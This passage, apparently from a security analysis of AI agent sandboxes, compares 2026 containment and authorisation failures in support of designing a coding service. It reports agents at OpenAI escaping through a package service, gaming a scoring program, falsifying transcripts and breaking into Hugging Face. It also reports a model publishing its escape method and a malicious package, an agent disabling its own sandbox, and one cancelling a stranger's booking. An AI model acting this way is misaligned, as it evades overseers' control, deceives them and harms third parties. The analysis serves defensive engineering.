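to the task's grants. A service with 20 operations and 100,000 customers would add up to two million pairs, of which Mira's task may need one or two. The agent can use only those accounts whose keys it has, but an attacker can supply a key along with the instructions, as in the Cowork case. An entry on the list is therefore a grant of everything the destination offers, to anyone it serves.

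Anthropic's fix narrows both sets. A new proxy intercepts traffic to the interface and passes only requests with the token issued to that virtual machine, which reduces K(d) to one account. The proxy also blocks request options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Without that block, F(d) could include contacting other destinations, so allowing one destination might give access to many more. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes tests where this happened with a different permitted service. The sandbox allowed connections only to the model's provider, but some agents reached other websites through the provider's own search and page-retrieval functions.

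Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But code that took control of the whole virtual machine might be able to interfere with that proxy. Mira's service seems better off with a proxy on the host, which can also identify the container that sent each request.

Docker made a similar mistake in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs. According to an October 2026 entry in stack.watch's list of published flaws, *Docker Sandboxes*, the product's credential proxy could forward a credential from inside the sandbox alongside the proxy's own. With some services, this could expose data to a stranger's account even though the operator had approved the destination.

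### An approval that outlasted its terms

On 30 November 2026, Docker patched CVE-2026-136998, another flaw in how the product handles credentials. Peyton Kennedy, who found it, describes it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. The flaw involved agent kits, which are packaged configurations that third parties can publish. After a developer had approved a kit once, a later update to the kit could send her real key to an attacker.

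Docker recorded the approved domains but did not check them again on later runs, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, explains that later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the AI service. After a developer agreed to send her Anthropic key to particular destinations, the kit could therefore specify a different one on a later run.

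The boundary in this case lay between the credential proxy and the outside network, and the design relied on a kit's configuration staying the same after the developer approved it. The microVM kept the key from the agent, as intended, but the proxy, which ran outside the microVM, could still send the key to an unauthorized third party.

The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. An attacker could run up charges with a model provider's key, or read private source code if a GitHub token allowed it. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test credential and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. This is weak reassurance, because Docker's log recorded that a connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key. Developers have to check the provider's billing and activity records to find out whether someone else used their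 key.

Version 0.55.0 sends a key only to destinations approved for it. IT之家 reports that it treats an approval without a destination as missing. This is a fail-safe default, since an incomplete old approval now permits nothing. The update can't secure an already leaked key, so the developer also has to replace any key that may have been exposed.

Docker Sandboxes had failed to maintain a restriction before. NVD's *CVE-2026-12539 Detail*, a US government record of a flaw published in June 2026, describes a block on one type of network traffic that the software applied when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. In a flaw published in November, a restart could restore outside access to a service in a sandbox after an operator had withdrawn it, because the software had kept the original request.

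Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the results of earlier checks applies to all three flaws. An operator who tests only a fresh installation would miss such flaws. Mira's operator should repeat the containment tests after a restart, after a configuration update and after withdrawing a permission.

### Trusted programs that used the agent's files

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, reported in July that trusted programs outside the sandbox had acted on files written inside it. Docker disclosed a flaw of this kind in November. Some sandboxes could change repository settings that the host's version-control program acted on, and this could cause it to run another program with the user's permissions. Docker fixed how its software handles those settings.

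The isolation can be perfect in such a case and still not prevent the harm, which occurs when a downstream component with more authority reads a file that the agent was allowed to write. It is therefore wrong to assume that a project file is only data.

For Mira's task, these programs include the code editor on her laptop if she downloads the agent's branch. The operator can't control the editor, so the service should warn her about changes to files that an editor might execute.

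File paths cause a related problem. In four of the 12 Docker Sandboxes flaws that stack.watch lists for 2026 up to mid-November, a path could lead outside its permitted folder. Commey had found the same weakness in approvals that named a file. One of the four, the most severe of the 12 at 9.4 out of 10, could let code inside a microVM read or change files on a Mac host through the software that shares folders between them. A separate kernel is therefore not enough to protect the host if the operator shares a folder with the virtual machine and the sharing software has a flaw.

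### The shared package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that August. The tests were meant to be isolated in a similar way to Mira's service, with a container for each run and separate controls on its network access. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others could browse through a controlled cache. Agents installed packages through Artifactory, an internal package service, so their containers would not have to contact public registries.

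OpenAI expected the service to give agents controlled access to packages. But the service could also make outside requests, agents could write to it, and many runs shared the same credential. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another there, which the shared credential allowed without any software flaw. Later they exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
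|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get outside through the package service; left messages there | No response described |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, a team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations |
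| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | The attack had ended | Detected suspicious activity, told Hugging Face and announced the incident |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. To contain an incident after it is detected, someone needs both the information and the authority to stop the run.

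At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They used login credentials that others had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The intrusion began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's processing system, another downstream component that treated dangerous input as data, handled the dataset in a way that allowed code to run. CoSAI adds that a permanent database password and a reusable network key made the damage worse.

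Much of what is known about the agents' behaviour comes from a separate investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part in the exchange.

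Many of the agents that did had tasks that were impossible as specified. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate passing answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

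The agents also found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one that ran. METR saw this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This gives Mira's service a practical reason to keep an audit record that the agent runtime can't write to.

METR's three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but no payment, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not examine the events in May or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so the account of those comes mainly from OpenAI.

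After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. Within days, agents found a different flaw in the same service. The repairs had closed the known routes, but isolation still depended on a large general-purpose program working correctly. OpenAI's later plan covers more of the system, including network protections across its research systems, several layers of confinement, regular automated security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

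### How the evaluation differed from a coding service

OpenAI ran these tests to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws, so it switched off the classifiers that normally restrict such work. It also ran the models without the standing instructions and automated review used in its products. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI attributes it mainly to an internal research model, which the technical report describes as a prototype not intended for release. Mira's service, by contrast, would repair tax rounding using a released model with its safeguards in place. By OpenAI's own assessment, the system-level guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

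The tasks also differed. Hundreds of agents were all trying to fool the same scoring program, so they benefited from sharing what they learned. Mira's agent has little to gain from an agent working on another customer's website. The incident therefore gives no usable estimate of how often a commercial coding agent would attack another company.

The earliest attempt in OpenAI's account happened in May, during a training run rather than a hacking test. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't open. After a long search, it tried to get outside through the package service. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. A coding agent that can't download a library it needs is in a similar position, and its container may also have access to a package service.

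The threat model for Mira's service already assumes that the model's safeguards may fail, so turning them off is a fair way to test the containers, the package service and the network controls, even though it is unlike normal use.

### An agent that misused its own access

CoSAI uses an incident from August 2026 to show that containment alone is not enough. A consumer agent running on Claude was trying to book a gym class and cancelled a stranger's reservation, which nobody had asked it to do. The gym's booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it. The agent had legitimate access to that system and had not escaped containment.

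CoSAI calls this a failure of authority rather than containment. In the terms used for Mira's service, let P(T) be everything the user of task T is entitled to have done for her, and G(T) everything the task's grants permit. Suppose the task causes an outside effect e.

- In a containment failure, e is outside G(T), because the isolation or the monitor let through something that no grant permits.
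- In an authorisation failure, e is inside G(T) but outside P(T), because a grant permits more than the user is entitled to.

The gym agent could cancel any reservation, but its user was entitled to cancel only her own. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the agent needed access to the booking system to do its job. The fix is for the booking system to check who owns a reservation before cancelling it. CoSAI recommends tying every action to a principal, an operation, a particular object and any conditions.

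Anthropic's April 2026 account of its Mythos Preview model, which CoSAI also discusses, describes a clearer containment failure. In a test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from its container and send a message. The model gained access to the wider internet from a system meant to reach only a few services. Then, without being asked, it published details of its method on several websites. Anthropic notes that the test computer was separate from the systems that hold the model and that the incident was not a full escape from containment.

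The distinction between containment and authorisation failures is harder to apply when an operator has left network access open by mistake. CoSAI classes two July 2026 incidents with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model as containment failures. In one, the model published a Python package that stole credentials and ran on 15 systems within an hour. In the other, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model created two false identities and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. But CoSAI says that in most of its examples, the agents used network access that someone had given them, on purpose or through misconfiguration. The misconfiguration cases are containment failures if G(T) lists what the operator meant to permit, and authorisation failures if it lists what the configuration permitted.

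When choosing a repair, it helps to know whether the barrier broke or the permission was too broad. In the Cowork and Docker key cases, the virtual machine held but the proxy allowed too much. The OpenAI incident involved both kinds of failure. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container, but the outbound network controls still blocked it. It then reached the internet through the package service, which had wider network access than the agent was supposed to have.

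### Eleven attacks by principle

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on AI products that researchers publicly disclosed in 2024 and 2025, and lists the security principles each attack violated. The table below groups the results by principle.

| Principle | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | All eleven | 11 |
| Least privilege | Microsoft Copilot, Devin (exposed ports), Devin (leaked secrets), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix | 6 |
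| Complete mediation | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | ChatGPT memory, Amp | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix | 2 |

Among the least-privilege cases, the coding agent Devin had a tool that made test websites public but could also expose all the agent's files. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but one such command was on its list of commands that didn't need approval.

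In the tamper-resistance cases, the agent could change the controls. Amp, another coding agent, could edit the settings that determined which commands it could run without approval. In ChatGPT's desktop program, text from a stranger could enter the stored memory and cause later conversations to leak. CoSAI describes a related case, published in March 2026, in which Claude Code found a way around a ban on one program and then switched its sandbox off when the sandbox blocked that route. The fix in such cases is to keep the settings where the agent can't write to them.

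In the DeepSeek and Terminal DiLLMa cases, the failure occurred when a downstream component displayed the agent's output. In the DeepSeek case, the output ran as code in the user's browser and could let an attacker take over their account. In Terminal DiLLMa, the terminal executed control codes in the output.

All eleven attacks violate secure information flow, so that principle does not distinguish them. The other counts depend partly on judgement. The paper's text assigns extra principles to two of the attacks, which would raise the totals for least privilege, complete mediation and tamper resistance to seven, four and three. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher's blog, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. They probably reflect his interests and the products he could test, although the paper calls the attacks representative.

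### The cases side by side

Brackets mark a repair inferred from the fault.

| Case | Boundary | Wrong assumption | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code settings, mid-2025 to January 2026 | Repository to developer's machine | Reading settings is harmless | Commands could run before consent | Read settings only after the user accepts the folder |
| Cowork upload, published May 2026 | Virtual machine to approved domain | An approved domain means an approved account | Files could reach an attacker's account | Accept only that virtual machine's token |
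| Docker Sandboxes network block, June 2026 | Sandbox to outside network | A block survives a restart | Data could leave despite the allowlist | (Apply the block whenever the network is rebuilt) |
| Docker Sandboxes extra credential, October 2026 | Sandbox to approved service | Only the proxy's credential will count | Data could reach another account | (Remove credentials that the sandbox supplies) |
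| Docker Sandboxes repository settings, November 2026 | Shared repository to host | Project settings are only data | Code could run on the host | Stop host commands from obeying those settings |
| Docker Sandboxes keys, patched 30 November 2026 | Credential proxy to outside network | A kit stays as the developer approved it | An attacker could obtain real keys | Check the approved destination for each key |
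| Pillar Security findings, July 2026 | Sandbox files to trusted programs | Files from the sandbox are safe to use | Actions outside the sandbox | (Confine the programs that use the files) |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Test container to internet | The container could reach only a few services | Unrequested publication of its method | (Enforce network limits outside the agent's control) |
| Mythos 5 package, disclosed July 2026 | Test system to public registry | The test could not affect real systems | A harmful package ran on 15 systems | Monitor evaluation logs as they arrive |
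| Mythos 5 at the UK institute, July 2026 | Test system to open-source project | The test could not affect real projects | False identities and a malicious proposal | (Restrict outside accounts and destinations) |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Containers to a shared service, then the internet | The package service only delivers packages | Break-in at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI | Restrict the service; add independent layers and monitoring |
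| Gym booking, August 2026 | Agent to booking system | Access to the system implies a right to every booking | A stranger lost a reservation | (Check who owns each booking) |
| Claude Code sandbox, published March 2026 | Agent to its own controls | The agent will leave its sandbox on | The agent ran without the sandbox | (Keep the controls out of its reach) |
| Eleven published attacks, 2024–2025 | Outside text to agent tools, memory or display | Varies; see the previous table | Mostly leaked data or unwanted commands | Narrower permissions, protected settings and safe display |

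Published cases can't show how often such failures occur. Docker Sandboxes had 12 listed flaws by mid-November, but a product with none may have had less scrutiny or a vendor that publishes less. If each flaw had an 80% chance of becoming public, 12 published flaws would suggest about 15 in total, whereas a 10% chance would suggest about 120. The list doesn't show which estimate is closer, how many people used the affected features, or how many tasks ran without trouble.

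The cases also do not show how many attacks the controls stopped. If a proxy blocks 10,000 harmful uploads and misses one, the public may hear only about the one it missed. Some successful attacks go unnoticed. CoSAI reports that Anthropic found the incidents in its own evaluations only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 past runs, and that the affected organisations had not noticed anything either.

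None of these cases involves a callback from a coding agent's container to its orchestrator. OpenAI's package service, a trusted service that many containers could contact, is the closest. Callbacks may have failed less often, but their failures may also be harder to find, because researchers can examine a program on their own laptops much more easily than a company's orchestrator.
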